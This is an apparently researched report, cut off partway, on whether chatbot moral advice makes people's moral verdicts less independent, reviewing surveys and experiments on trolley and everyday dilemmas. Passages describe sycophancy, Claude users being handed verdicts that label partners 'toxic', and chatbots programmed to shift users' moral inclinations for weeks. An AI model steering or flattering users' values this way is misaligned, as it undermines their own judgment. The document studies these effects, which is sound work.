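# Does AI moral advice make human moral judgments less independent?

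## What does it mean for moral judgments to be independent, and why would AI advice matter?

AI moral advice is guidance about right and wrong from an artificial intelligence system, today mostly a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. Developers then tune the models, partly with ratings from people, to give answers that users find helpful. For example, someone describes a quarrel with her sister, asks "am I wrong?", and within seconds gets an answer with reasons. That answer is a moral verdict, a judgment about whether a particular act is right or wrong.

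People have always taken moral advice, from parents, priests, friends and newspaper columnists. There are many such advisers, and they disagree with each other. A single chatbot can reach more people than any columnist ever did. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, a study by Zheng, Law and colleagues of who seeks moral advice from AI, cites OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. If the model behind a chatbot has a blind spot, many people could pick it up at once, including the friend who would normally have objected.

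That worry rests on three claims, and any of them could turn out false:

1. Advice moves verdicts. Experimenters can test this by giving advice to some people at random, withholding it from others, and comparing what the two groups conclude.
2. Many people receive the same advice. To test this, researchers can put the same moral questions to several models, many times and in the words of different users, and count how often the answers agree.
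3. Independent human judgment would otherwise have offset the adviser's errors. Here the test is to collect verdicts from people who had no advice and see whether they go wrong in different places from the model, and from one another.

The worry holds only if AI advice changes people's verdicts, pushes them in the same direction, and replaces judgments that were more independent. If verdicts don't change, it hardly matters how many people read the same answer. If a chatbot mostly tells each user what they already think (a tendency known as sycophancy), people may stay wrong, but in different ways. The assumption that human judgments were more independent to begin with is the easiest to accept without checking. Models learn from human writing, so their mistakes may be ones people were already making. Whole societies have also shared moral errors without AI, as when they took slavery for granted.

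Even if all three claims hold, AI advice could still improve moral judgments. An adviser who judges better than most people might reduce their errors overall while making the remaining errors coincide. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many errors the advice removes, how often the remaining ones coincide, and what the group does with its disagreements. The classic reason to think that independence has value beyond individual accuracy is the Condorcet jury theorem. Under the theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

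### Senses of independence

In everyday talk, a person with independent judgment thinks for herself. She weighs the reasons and could defend her conclusion without citing whoever gave it to her.

People who study group decisions usually call judgments independent when their errors are uncorrelated, meaning that one person's error on a given question does not make another's more likely. Independence in this sense is a relation between people, so examining one person alone cannot show whether that person's judgment is independent. When errors are correlated, people are wrong about the same cases more often than chance would produce.

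Independence can also mean that two judgments have no common cause, so nothing has influenced both. Hardly any two moral judgments are independent in this sense, because people share languages, schools and laws. But a common cause doesn't necessarily make people's errors correlated. Two people might take the same course in careful reading and make fewer mistakes afterwards, and their remaining mistakes might still be unrelated. If two people consult the same chatbot, their judgments have a common cause, but whether their errors are correlated depends on how closely they follow its advice and whether it misleads them about the same cases.

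An example shows how these can differ. Ruth and Omar both know that Lena plans to quit her job, and both have promised her to keep quiet. Lena's manager, whom they also like, asks each of them separately whether he should build next year's team around her. Ruth asks a chatbot what to do. It sets out the manager's interest in the truth and the harm to the rest of the team, gives the promise almost no weight, and concludes that she should tell him. Ruth spends an evening checking each step, raises two objections, gets sensible replies, and finally agrees. Omar does the same on his own with the same chatbot. Suppose that breaking the promise is wrong. Then both friends are wrong for the same reason, although both thought hard and neither copied anyone. They checked the considerations the chatbot set out, but their mistake was about the promise, which it barely mentioned.

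Now suppose Omar had skipped the chatbot and done what his grandmother told him, without reflection. He would not have thought for himself, but his mistakes would have had no particular connection with Ruth's, and the two might well have disagreed and talked it over.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each friend misjudges 20 cases in 100 without advice, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be wrong in about 4 cases. In about 32 others, only one will be wrong, so they might catch the mistake by talking. Now suppose both adopt every verdict of an adviser who misjudges 10 cases in 100. Each friend is wrong half as often as before, but they are both wrong in 10 cases instead of about 4, and neither can correct the other because they always reach the same verdict.

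From here on, "independence" means uncorrelated errors, and the other two senses go by their own descriptions.

Talk of error assumes that moral verdicts can be mistaken, which some philosophers deny, but the argument doesn't need a full theory of moral truth. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) treat a value judgment as distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's own deeper values. By that standard, Ruth errs if she cares a great deal about keeping promises and the conversation led her to lose sight of that. But if Ruth and Omar hold different values, the same verdict can be an error for her and correct for him, which makes it much harder to say that many users share one mistake.

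### The switch and footbridge dilemmas

Most experiments on AI moral advice use questions very different from Ruth's, such as dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch dilemma, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander is on a bridge over the track beside a large man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it. The philosopher Philippa Foot wrote the first trolley case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the footbridge case.

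In both dilemmas, one death saves five people. A utilitarian judges acts by their total consequences, so a simple utilitarian would act in both cases. A deontologist judges acts by rules or duties that consequences do not simply override, such as a duty not to use a person merely as a means. Deontologists commonly reject the push because it uses the man's body to stop the trolley, and many allow the switch because the death there is a side effect. Most people asked about the two cases also approve of the switch and disapprove of the push.

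The dilemmas suit experiments on advice. Each verdict is a yes or a no, which makes the answers easy to count. The story contains all the facts, so advice can do little to sway participants by giving them new information, as it could with a question about medicine or tax. Because there are respectable arguments on both sides, an experimenter can write short, credible advice for either verdict and assign it at random. The usual pattern of answers is also well known, so departures from it are easy to spot.

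Experiments that use moral dilemmas such as the footbridge case have two limitations. First, philosophers disagree about the right answers, especially in the footbridge case, so an experiment that changes people's verdicts there shows influence but does not yet show error. It is direct evidence about whether advice changes verdicts, but only indirect evidence about whether people come to share mistakes. Second, these dilemmas are far from ordinary life. Participants with no stake in the outcome may give way more easily than someone deciding about her own marriage. They may also give way less easily, since people in distress may rely more on whoever answers them.

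### How many people ask

No survey here gives a clean count of people who bring moral questions to chatbots, but several come close from different sides.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% said they use chatbots (The Next Web, 2026). Of all respondents, 44% had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft Copilot and 6% Claude. By these figures, about nine in ten chatbot users have tried the same product, ChatGPT. The survey also found that one in ten adults uses chatbots for emotional support (Pew Research Center, 2026), where questions about who behaved badly are bound to come up.

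Zheng and colleagues asked 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" Answers ranged from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Participants were recruited through the online platform Prolific and balanced by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. Religious people tended to ask more often. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between asking a chatbot and calling oneself religious was 0.21 in the first sample and 0.27 in the second. The correlation with religious practice (prayer and attendance at services) was 0.31 and 0.33, and this link remained after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and political leaning.

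Zheng and colleagues found that religious participants sought moral advice more often from everyone, and that this general habit statistically accounted for 81% of the link with religious practice in the first sample and 66% in the second. Each sample captures only one point in time, so the researchers cannot establish what causes what. If the general habit does explain the link, the people who consult chatbots most are also hearing from other people, so one bad answer is not the only advice they get. That protection weakens if the other people have asked the same chatbot.

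A survey by Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University in North Carolina, gives a more direct estimate of how many people seek such advice. YouGov conducted the interviews between 18 and 22 May 2026. The survey found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and it put detailed questions to 1,000 of those users. Of these, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice about difficult situations with others, 31% had used it to think through major family issues, and 26% had explored their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs with it. The 53% applies only to this group, not to all Americans, and amounts to roughly 14% of adults online if nobody outside the group does the same. The survey also found that 47% of these users regularly use two or more bots or personalities, though this may not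 give them a second opinion, because two personalities may run on the same model.

Trust in AI advice is a separate matter from its use. In November 2025 Barna, a polling company that specialises in religion, surveyed 1,514 US adults for a series it produces with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30% of adults, and 34% of practising Christians, agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. A Pew survey of 5,023 US adults from 9 to 15 June 2025 gave a quite different impression. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found that 73% wanted AI to play "no role at all" in advising people about their faith in God, and only 11% thought it should play a large or small role.

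Opinion may have shifted a little between June and November, but the differences between the questions probably explain more of the gap. Pew asked what role AI should have in society. Barna asked whether people agreed with a statement comparing two advisers, and some respondents tend to agree with any statement in a poll. Someone can also think AI should have no role in religion and still rate a particular AI no worse than a particular pastor. Pew's method is more reliable because its panel is recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, whereas Barna filled quotas online and had a partner with a commercial interest in the subject. Both questions are about faith, and neither measures how many people ask a chatbot whether they did something wrong.

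Chat records get around the gap between what people tell pollsters and what they do. Sharma and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with software that groups and summarises chats without showing them to researchers. One of their measures is "value judgment distortion potential", which covers users handing moral judgments over to the model. Claude Opus 4.5, itself an Anthropic model, rated the conversations that had passed an initial screening. Anthropic published the frequencies in a post on the study:

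| Level | What it looks like | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user now and then asks the model's opinion on values but keeps the final say | about 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the model to settle what is right or wrong | about 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgment over | about 1 in 2,100 |

Together these make up about 2% of conversations, or about 0.5% if only moderate and severe cases are counted. Much of the sample is programming and office work, so the share among personal conversations must be higher. For all three kinds of distortion tracked (of beliefs, values and actions), the moderate or severe rate was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% in software development. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale,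 so the model could still have confused mild cases with moderate ones.

The 7,883 moderate and severe cases look much like Ruth's evening, except that users rarely objected. They asked for verdicts, most often on the character of someone in their lives, and the model gave them, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Sharma and colleagues found no demonstrable harm to a user's values in the sample, but they could only detect it if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and a user who had accepted the model's verdict would see nothing to regret. In a separate set of chats that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average.

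The study provides evidence on whether people think for themselves when they ask Claude for a verdict. It provides little on correlated error, because the researchers rated conversations one at a time and did not check whether users with similar quarrels got similar answers.

Anthropic later counted requests for advice of every kind in a sample of roughly 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In about 38,000 of them, or 6%, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of nine categories, which also included relationships, parenting and career. Counting only the ethics category would miss much of the moral advice, since a question about whether to forgive a brother, for example, would most naturally go under relationships.

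## How far does one piece of AI advice move a moral verdict?

To measure how far AI advice moves a moral verdict, researchers need experiments that assign the advice at random. Chat records can show people asking a model for a verdict, but not what they would have concluded without the advice.

Most later work starts from an experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. They first asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. They asked several times on 14 December 2022, in the chatbot's first month, using different words and a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

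A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents online. Each participant read either the switch or the footbridge dilemma, along with a screenshot of one of the six answers, and then judged whether it was right to sacrifice the one person. Some participants were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human", while others saw the same answer attributed to a moral advisor, with no mention of ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each participant to one of 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two advisors and three versions of each answer.

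Afterwards, the researchers asked participants who had advised them and which side the advice took. They analysed only the 767 participants (41%) who got both right, as they had committed to do in advance.

The advice made a large difference in the footbridge dilemma. In a follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), 63% of participants approved of pushing the man when ChatGPT's answer favoured the sacrifice, and 25% did when it opposed the sacrifice. When the same answers were attributed to a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. The majority verdict therefore depended on which answer participants read, though most thought they would have reached the same verdict without it. Advice from either source also moved verdicts in the switch dilemma, and in each case chance alone would produce a difference that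 large less than once in a thousand such experiments.

### What the 38-point gap means

The gap between 63% and 25% is 38 percentage points. One way to interpret it is to sort participants into four groups by how they would respond to each kind of advice. Some would approve of the push whatever the advice, and some would always reject it. Followers would give the verdict the advice favored, and contrarians would give the opposite one.

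When the advice favours the push, the people who approve are the constant approvers and the followers, together 63%. When the advice opposes it, they are the constant approvers and the contrarians, together 25%. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant approvers:

followers − contrarians = 63% − 25% = 38%

If nobody does the opposite of what the advice says, 38% of participants are followers, 25% always approve and 37% always reject. We call the share of followers the adoption share, *a*. If 5% of participants were contrarians, *a* would be 43%. It can't exceed 63%, because every follower approves when the advice favours the push, and only 63% of participants approved in that case. The low end of that range is more believable, since few people have a reason to defy a paragraph in a five-minute survey.

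The adoption share includes people whose verdict the advice didn't change, such as those who would have rejected the push anyway and were advised to reject it. The experiment had no group that received no advice, so it can't show how much of the 38-point difference came from each kind of advice. If 30% of people would have approved unaided, favourable advice changed 33 verdicts in 100 and opposing advice changed only 5. If 50% would have approved, the numbers are 13 and 25. Most people in other studies reject the push, so ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice probably accounts for most of the difference.

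The adoption share is more useful for measuring independence, though. A follower's verdict depends on the adviser even when the follower would have agreed anyway, and it will be wrong when the adviser is wrong.

The 38% figure is rough. If the 767 people were spread evenly, each group had about 96 members, which gives the gap a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The exclusion of 59% of participants is a bigger problem. If none of them had paid attention to the advice, the gap across everyone would have been about 16 points. Leaving them out is defensible, because someone who types a question to a chatbot normally reads the reply. But the check came after the verdict. Some participants who rejected the advice might have misremembered it as agreeing with them, failed the check and been excluded, which would leave too high a share of people who followed the advice.

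The case was also hypothetical, and the model is long obsolete. Krügel and colleagues note that by the time of the follow-up paper, ChatGPT recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer took a side. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a current chatbot would affect people's judgments about the dilemma, but it does measure how people respond to a short answer that takes a side.

### Repeating the test with other people and other cases

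The same team got nearly the same result in May 2023, again with the footbridge dilemma. Among participants who read ChatGPT's advice with its arguments, 70% approved of the push after advice for it and 27% after advice against it. With the moral advisor, the figures were 75% and 18%. The repeat makes a chance result unlikely, but it used the same recruiting platform and two of the same six answers.

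*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a group that received no advice, in a study of 1,925 people in Japan. In January 2024, 111 people answered both trolley questions and two others unaided. In February, another 1,814 each answered one of the four questions after reading a comment attributed to ChatGPT or to an expert. GPT-4, a later model than the one from 2022, wrote all the comments. Eight students rated how persuasive the comments were, and Ikeda chose ones of similar strength for each side.

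Without advice, 50.5% of participants approved of pulling the lever in the switch dilemma. Approval rose when the advice was for pulling it and fell when the advice was against, whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to an expert. In the footbridge dilemma, 22.5% of those who got no advice approved of the push, and advice made no detectable difference.

Ikeda suggests that this result came to light only because the study had a group without advice. That doesn't explain the disagreement. Such a group can show which kind of advice did the moving, but the 38-point gap lies between two groups that both got advice, and Ikeda had those groups too, with over 100 people in each. A gap anywhere near 38 points would have been obvious. The two experiments really do conflict. (Ikeda's unadvised group also came from a separate survey, so chance did not decide who went without advice. That weakens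 comparisons with it but doesn't affect comparisons among the people who got advice.)

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg in Germany, reports four experiments with a much larger set of cases. In the first, 1,168 people, mostly students, worked through nine dilemmas that ranged from choosing between a train and a bus to deciding who dies in a lifeboat. A control group got no advice. Before each decision, everyone else read a few sentences of advice written by ChatGPT but attributed to either an AI or a human moral expert. Wolff randomly assigned utilitarian or deontological advice for each dilemma.

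Participants' decisions matched the advice 54.8% of the time with the AI and 54.1% with the human adviser. When the side of the advice is random, people who ignore it still match it half the time. If *m* is the matching rate, the gap between how often people choose an option when advised for it and when advised against it is 2*m* − 1, or roughly 10 percentage points for the AI and 8 for the human. That is about a quarter of what Krügel and colleagues found.

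### Advice to people who have already decided

In the experiments so far, people read the advice before giving any verdict. But people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel often already have a view, so a better test for their situation would check whether advice can reverse that view.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in person with 130 people in Japan, 74 of them aged 65 to 83 and the rest 19 to 28. Participants first judged the switch and footbridge dilemmas on a six-point scale. An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT typing out arguments against it from five perspectives. Participants read the text aloud and judged again. Across both age groups, 32% reversed their verdict in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma.

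Among the older participants the figures were 39% and 41%, and among the younger ones 23% and 32%. The age difference could be due to chance, though it was clearer in the switch dilemma when the researchers measured how far people moved along the scale. It is also hard to interpret, because 84% of the younger participants had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older ones. Nobody received a counterargument from a human, and nobody answered twice without seeing a counterargument, so some of the reversals may be ordinary wavering. Reading aloud a case against your own answer in front of an experimenter is also a much stronger treatment than seeing a reply on a phone.

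Wolff tried the same sequence with milder advice and got far fewer reversals. Among people whose first verdict the advice opposed, 15 of 134 reversed it in the footbridge dilemma and 19 of 143 in the switch dilemma. These counts include both people advised by the AI and people advised by a human.

Most of these results can be converted to rough estimates of the adoption share. For people who gave no earlier verdict, the estimate is the difference in how often they gave a particular verdict when the advice favored it and when the advice opposed it. For people who had already decided, it is the share who reversed their verdict when the advice opposed it. All the estimates assume that nobody moves against the advice.

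| Experiment | Case | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, 2023 | Footbridge | 38% | 55% |
| Krügel and colleagues, 2025 | Footbridge | 43% | 57% |
| Wolff, advice before the verdict | Eight dilemmas | about 10% | about 8% |
| Wolff, advice after the verdict | Footbridge | 11% (both advisers together) | – |
| Wolff, advice after the verdict | Switch | 13% (both advisers together) | – |
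| Tamura and colleagues | Footbridge | 37% | not tested |
| Tamura and colleagues | Switch | 32% | not tested |

Ikeda's footbridge result would be near zero. So one piece of AI advice determines the verdict of between almost nobody and about 38% of people. There is no good reason to treat 38% as the true value and the other results as noise.

The results probably vary partly because the experiments differed in how strongly they tried to persuade participants. Wolff asked for cautious wording, framed as a suggestion, to avoid provoking resistance. The adviser also argued from duties in one dilemma and from consequences in the next, which probably made it less credible. Participants in the ChatGPT experiments read one answer about one case, and the analysis excluded everyone who couldn't recall it.

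People who were less sure of themselves changed their verdicts more. In the experiment by Tamura and colleagues, participants who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their verdict on it. In the switch dilemma, those who were less confident in their first answer were also more likely to reverse it. Ikeda found more change among people who generally struggle to make decisions, but that study relied on participants' own reports of what they would have answered without advice. Neither study found that trust in AI predicted change. If people turn to a chatbot mainly when they are unsure, its users may be easier to sway than the average participant in these studies, who had not asked for advice.

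A yes-or-no verdict can also hide smaller shifts in judgment. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months working with an assistant in command exercises. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war and chose one of five steps on a scale that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. Step 1 sacrificed all the soldiers and saved all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths. Step 5 did the reverse, with about 4 million deaths.

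The median first answer was 2. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant step 5, and the median rose to 3, one of the three steps between the median first answer and the advice. About half of the cadets changed their answer (20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one).

Then the same assistant recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more people died overall, and the median fell back to 2. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers after the first recommendation, 16 returned to their original answers. No cadets answered three times without advice, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the advice from second thoughts. But every cadet who changed their answer in the last round moved towards the new advice, which would be odd if they were only having second thoughts.

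### Why the effective direction differs

The experiments differ on which advice changes people's judgments and by how much. In Wolff's first experiment, deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% when it came from the AI and by 78% when it came from a human. In an average dilemma, either increase raises the probability of that choice from about 42% to 56%. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect from either source. In the ChatGPT experiments the opposite seems to have happened, with utilitarian advice persuading many people to approve of an act that most people reject. Ikeda found that both kinds of advice worked in the switch dilemma and neither worked in the footbridge dilemma.

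One simple explanation is that advice can only change the minds of people who don't already agree with it. If three-quarters of people already reject the push, advice against it can change few minds. That probably explains why utilitarian advice produced most of the effect in the ChatGPT experiments. It doesn't explain Wolff's result, because unadvised participants in that study were fairly evenly split, so utilitarian advice could have changed many minds.

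Ikeda proposes that reasoned advice can't shift a verdict that rests on a strong negative feeling, such as horror at pushing a man to his death. Another of Ikeda's questions gives this some support. It asked people to choose between a male surgeon with 20 years' experience and a female surgeon with 30. Only 21.6% of unadvised people chose the man, nearly the same share as approved of the push. Advice in favour of the male surgeon raised that share, which shows that advice can persuade people to give an unpopular answer, but advice in favour of the push had no effect in that study. Wolff found a similar pattern. Of 103 people who had rejected the push and then read utilitarian advice, 5 changed their minds, compared with 10 of 31 who had approved of it and then read deontological advice.

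But the experiment by Tamura and colleagues shows that people can overcome this aversion. At first 35 participants approved of pushing the man and 95 rejected it, and 48 then reversed their verdict. Even if all 35 approvers switched, at least 13 of the other 95 must have switched to approving. That is 14%, nearly three times Wolff's rate, and the true figure is probably higher. These participants were also Japanese, which counts against Ikeda's suggestion that Japanese people may be especially hard to argue out of this aversion.

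Wolff suggests instead that advice works best when it points towards what people already regard as decent. On this account, people who have made a harsh or selfish choice readily accept a reminder of the ordinary rule, while those who followed the rule readily dismiss advice to break it. Everyday cases about helping and donating fit this account. Of the 105 people who first made the selfish choice, 31 reversed it after altruistic advice, but only 20 of the 187 who first made the altruistic choice reversed it after selfish advice.

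But the pattern disappears when the advice comes first. In another of Wolff's experiments, people read AI advice on twenty everyday dilemmas before choosing. Selfish advice raised the odds of a selfish choice by 65%, and altruistic advice cut them by 25%, so the selfish advice had, if anything, the larger effect. Perhaps people defend a decent choice once they have made it but are open to a worse one beforehand. This is a guess, because the two experiments used different people and mostly different cases.

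Wolff also suggests that giving reasons weakens utilitarian advice by drawing attention to the harm. This is the least convincing of the explanations. ChatGPT's answers in 2022 gave reasons too, and they apparently persuaded many people to approve of the push. In the follow-up experiment, removing the reasons made no detectable difference.

None of the experiments varied the wording, the case and the timing separately, so the disagreement remains unresolved. It matters for shared error because, if advice can only pull people towards what most of them already believe, a widely used chatbot would mainly entrench the mistakes a society already makes. If advice can also persuade people to accept verdicts that most would otherwise reject, the chatbot could spread mistakes that used to be rare. The footbridge results from the ChatGPT experiments and from Tamura and colleagues suggest that advice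 can persuade people to accept such verdicts, at least for a few minutes.

### Human advice moves people just as much

Human advice appears to move people at least as far as AI advice does, so a sceptic can fairly ask why this is a worry about AI. In the 2023 footbridge experiment, the answers had more effect when attributed to a moral advisor than to ChatGPT, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Ikeda found similar effects from ChatGPT and from experts. Tossell and colleagues found no difference between robot and human assistants, but their human group had only 21 cadets, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

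Wolff found that AI and human advice had about the same influence in all four experiments, except that people followed altruistic advice more readily from a human in everyday dilemmas involving strangers or distant acquaintances. In another experiment, participants got advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the advice conflicted, they chose based on what it said and how helpful it seemed, and showed no general preference for either adviser.

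These comparisons are narrow because the human and AI advice was the same. In the experiments by Krügel and colleagues, Ikeda, and Wolff, a language model wrote the "human" advice too, and only the name attached to it changed. The human assistants in the cadet study were real colleagues, but they gave the same recommendations as the robot. So the experiments show that knowing advice comes from an AI does little to reduce its influence. They don't show how a chatbot compares with a sister or an old friend, who might be more persuasive and might also give quite different advice.

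Even if human advisers are more persuasive, as the sceptic claims, a chatbot can shift a group's verdict further because it gives everyone the same advice. Suppose 1,000 people facing the footbridge question each ask a different friend, and the friends are evenly divided. With an adoption share of 55%, about 275 people take their approval from a friend and about 275 take their disapproval from one, so the effects roughly cancel out. If all 1,000 instead ask the same chatbot and it favours the push, an adoption share of only 38% means that 380 people take their approval from it. Krügel and colleagues similarly conclude that AI did not create people's susceptibility to moral advice, but that its ubiquity makes the social consequences worse.

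A sceptic could reply that friends aren't evenly divided on most questions, that plenty of human advisers also have large audiences, and that people who ask the same chatbot don't necessarily get the same answer. In December 2022, ChatGPT argued both sides of the question, depending on how Krügel and colleagues phrased it. They consider this inconsistency a defect, and it is one for anyone relying on the advice. Across many users, though, it would have steered them toward different verdicts, much as divided friends do.

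## Do conversations with a chatbot change moral views for longer?

The experiments so far measured people's verdicts within minutes of a short piece of advice. If the effect ends there, a chatbot influences only people's judgments about the questions they bring to it. But if a conversation changes someone's moral judgment for weeks, it could also affect cases they never asked about. People who had talked to the same chatbot might then go on making the same mistakes after they stopped using it.

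Two research groups have looked for changes that last two weeks. Both report finding them, but one has much better evidence than the other.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed one to reason from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed each dilemma with it, for two or three exchanges on average, and then gave a verdict. Two weeks later, they judged the same 20 dilemmas again without a chatbot.

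Lyu and colleagues estimated people's utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately, because a change in how often people approve of harm could come from either one. Someone who approves of pushing the man off the footbridge may care a great deal about the five people on the track, or may not mind killing very much. To estimate each inclination, they used process dissociation, a method based on two kinds of dilemma that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced in 2013.

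In an invented example, a ferry is taking on water and a sailor is trapped behind a door that the captain can seal. In one version, sealing the door drowns the sailor but saves 40 passengers. In the other, doing so drowns the sailor and only keeps some cargo dry. Someone who cares only about consequences would seal the door for the passengers but not for the cargo. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent person would refuse both times. The passenger version is called incongruent because the two inclinations conflict, and the cargo version congruent because both reject the harm. Participants judged ten dilemmas of each kind.

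The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability *U*. When they don't, they reject the harm simply because it is harm with probability *D*, and otherwise they accept it. So:

share of harms rejected in congruent dilemmas = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

share of harms rejected in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*. Dividing the second by (1 − *U*) then gives *D*.

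Suppose Anna rejects the harm in 9 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 5 of 10 incongruent ones. Her *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her *D* is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Ben rejects it in 5 of 10 dilemmas of each kind, so his *U* is 0 and his *D* is 0.5. Anna and Ben approve of harm equally often in incongruent dilemmas like the footbridge one, but Anna approves of it to save lives, while Ben approves just as often when the harm does little good.

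The table gives the average scores in the first experiment. They are standardised, so 0 is roughly the average across all participants and all three rounds.

| Chatbot | Inclination measured | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
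| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the moral inclination its arguments were based on and had no detectable effect on the other inclination. The utilitarian chatbot therefore seems to have made people give more weight to consequences without making them more comfortable with harm.

Right after the conversations, the gap between the two groups was *d* = 0.90 for deontological inclination and *d* = 0.98 for utilitarian inclination. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.90 means the average person in the higher group scores above about 82% of the lower group. Two weeks later the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, which on the same assumption puts the average person in the higher group above about 70% and 77% of the lower group.

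These are large effects for a few exchanges per dilemma. Each of these chatbots argued from the same principle 20 times, whereas Wolff's adviser switched between principles, and its utilitarian advice had no detectable effect. Consistency may make a moral adviser more persuasive, but nobody has tested this directly.

The gap between the groups shrank by about 40% for deontological inclination and by a quarter for utilitarian inclination, which is more than the slight decay Lyu and colleagues describe. They also suggest that utilitarian shifts last better, because only the deontological decline was statistically significant. But the two declines in the table, 0.23 and 0.16, are too close together to give that claim much support.

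The researchers interpret the persistence as private acceptance, meaning that people changed their views instead of going along with the chatbot for the moment. The last round is evidence against mere compliance, since participants no longer had a chatbot to agree with. But they were judging the same 20 dilemmas, and some may have remembered and repeated their earlier verdicts without having changed the principles they would apply to a new case. New dilemmas in the last round would have helped to distinguish changed principles from remembered verdicts.

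### Effects on views about policy

In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the change carries over to other questions, though only on the same day. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot or a control group that judged the 20 dilemmas alone. Compared with the control group, the deontological chatbot raised deontological inclination (*d* = 0.77) and this time also lowered utilitarian inclination (*d* = −0.75), while the utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination (*d* = 0.67) and left deontological inclination unchanged. The immediate effect therefore appeared again with new participants.

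Participants then rated 11 policies, imagining that their local government was considering them. These included abortion rights, compulsory organ donation and a ban on most private gun ownership. The chatbots had not discussed any of the policies. The deontological chatbot appeared to reduce agreement with 10 of the policies, and willingness to vote for all 11, by raising participants' deontological inclination. The largest reductions in agreement were for abortion rights (0.52 points on a seven-point scale), mandatory vaccination (0.44) and compulsory organ donation (0.43). The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind.

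The reductions applied to policies from both sides of the party divide, covering gun restrictions and, for voting, the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this because the survey presented every policy as new, and they reasoned that people more worried about doing wrong would rather leave things as they are.

These policy results are weaker evidence than the shifts in inclination. Each is an indirect effect, calculated by multiplying how much the chatbot raised a person's deontological inclination by how strongly that inclination correlates with opposing the policy. Random assignment supports only the first number, and the correlation could have other causes. For example, religious people might score higher on deontological inclination and also oppose abortion, even if neither causes the other. A direct comparison of the groups' average policy ratings would be more convincing,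 but the paper's main text does not include one.

### A chatbot that argues against each first rating

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary cases. Fifty-three young adults at the University of Hong Kong rated eight events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. In another, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him.

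After each rating, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot that ran on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The chatbot discussed the event in four of these conversations and something neutral in the other four, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the event again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

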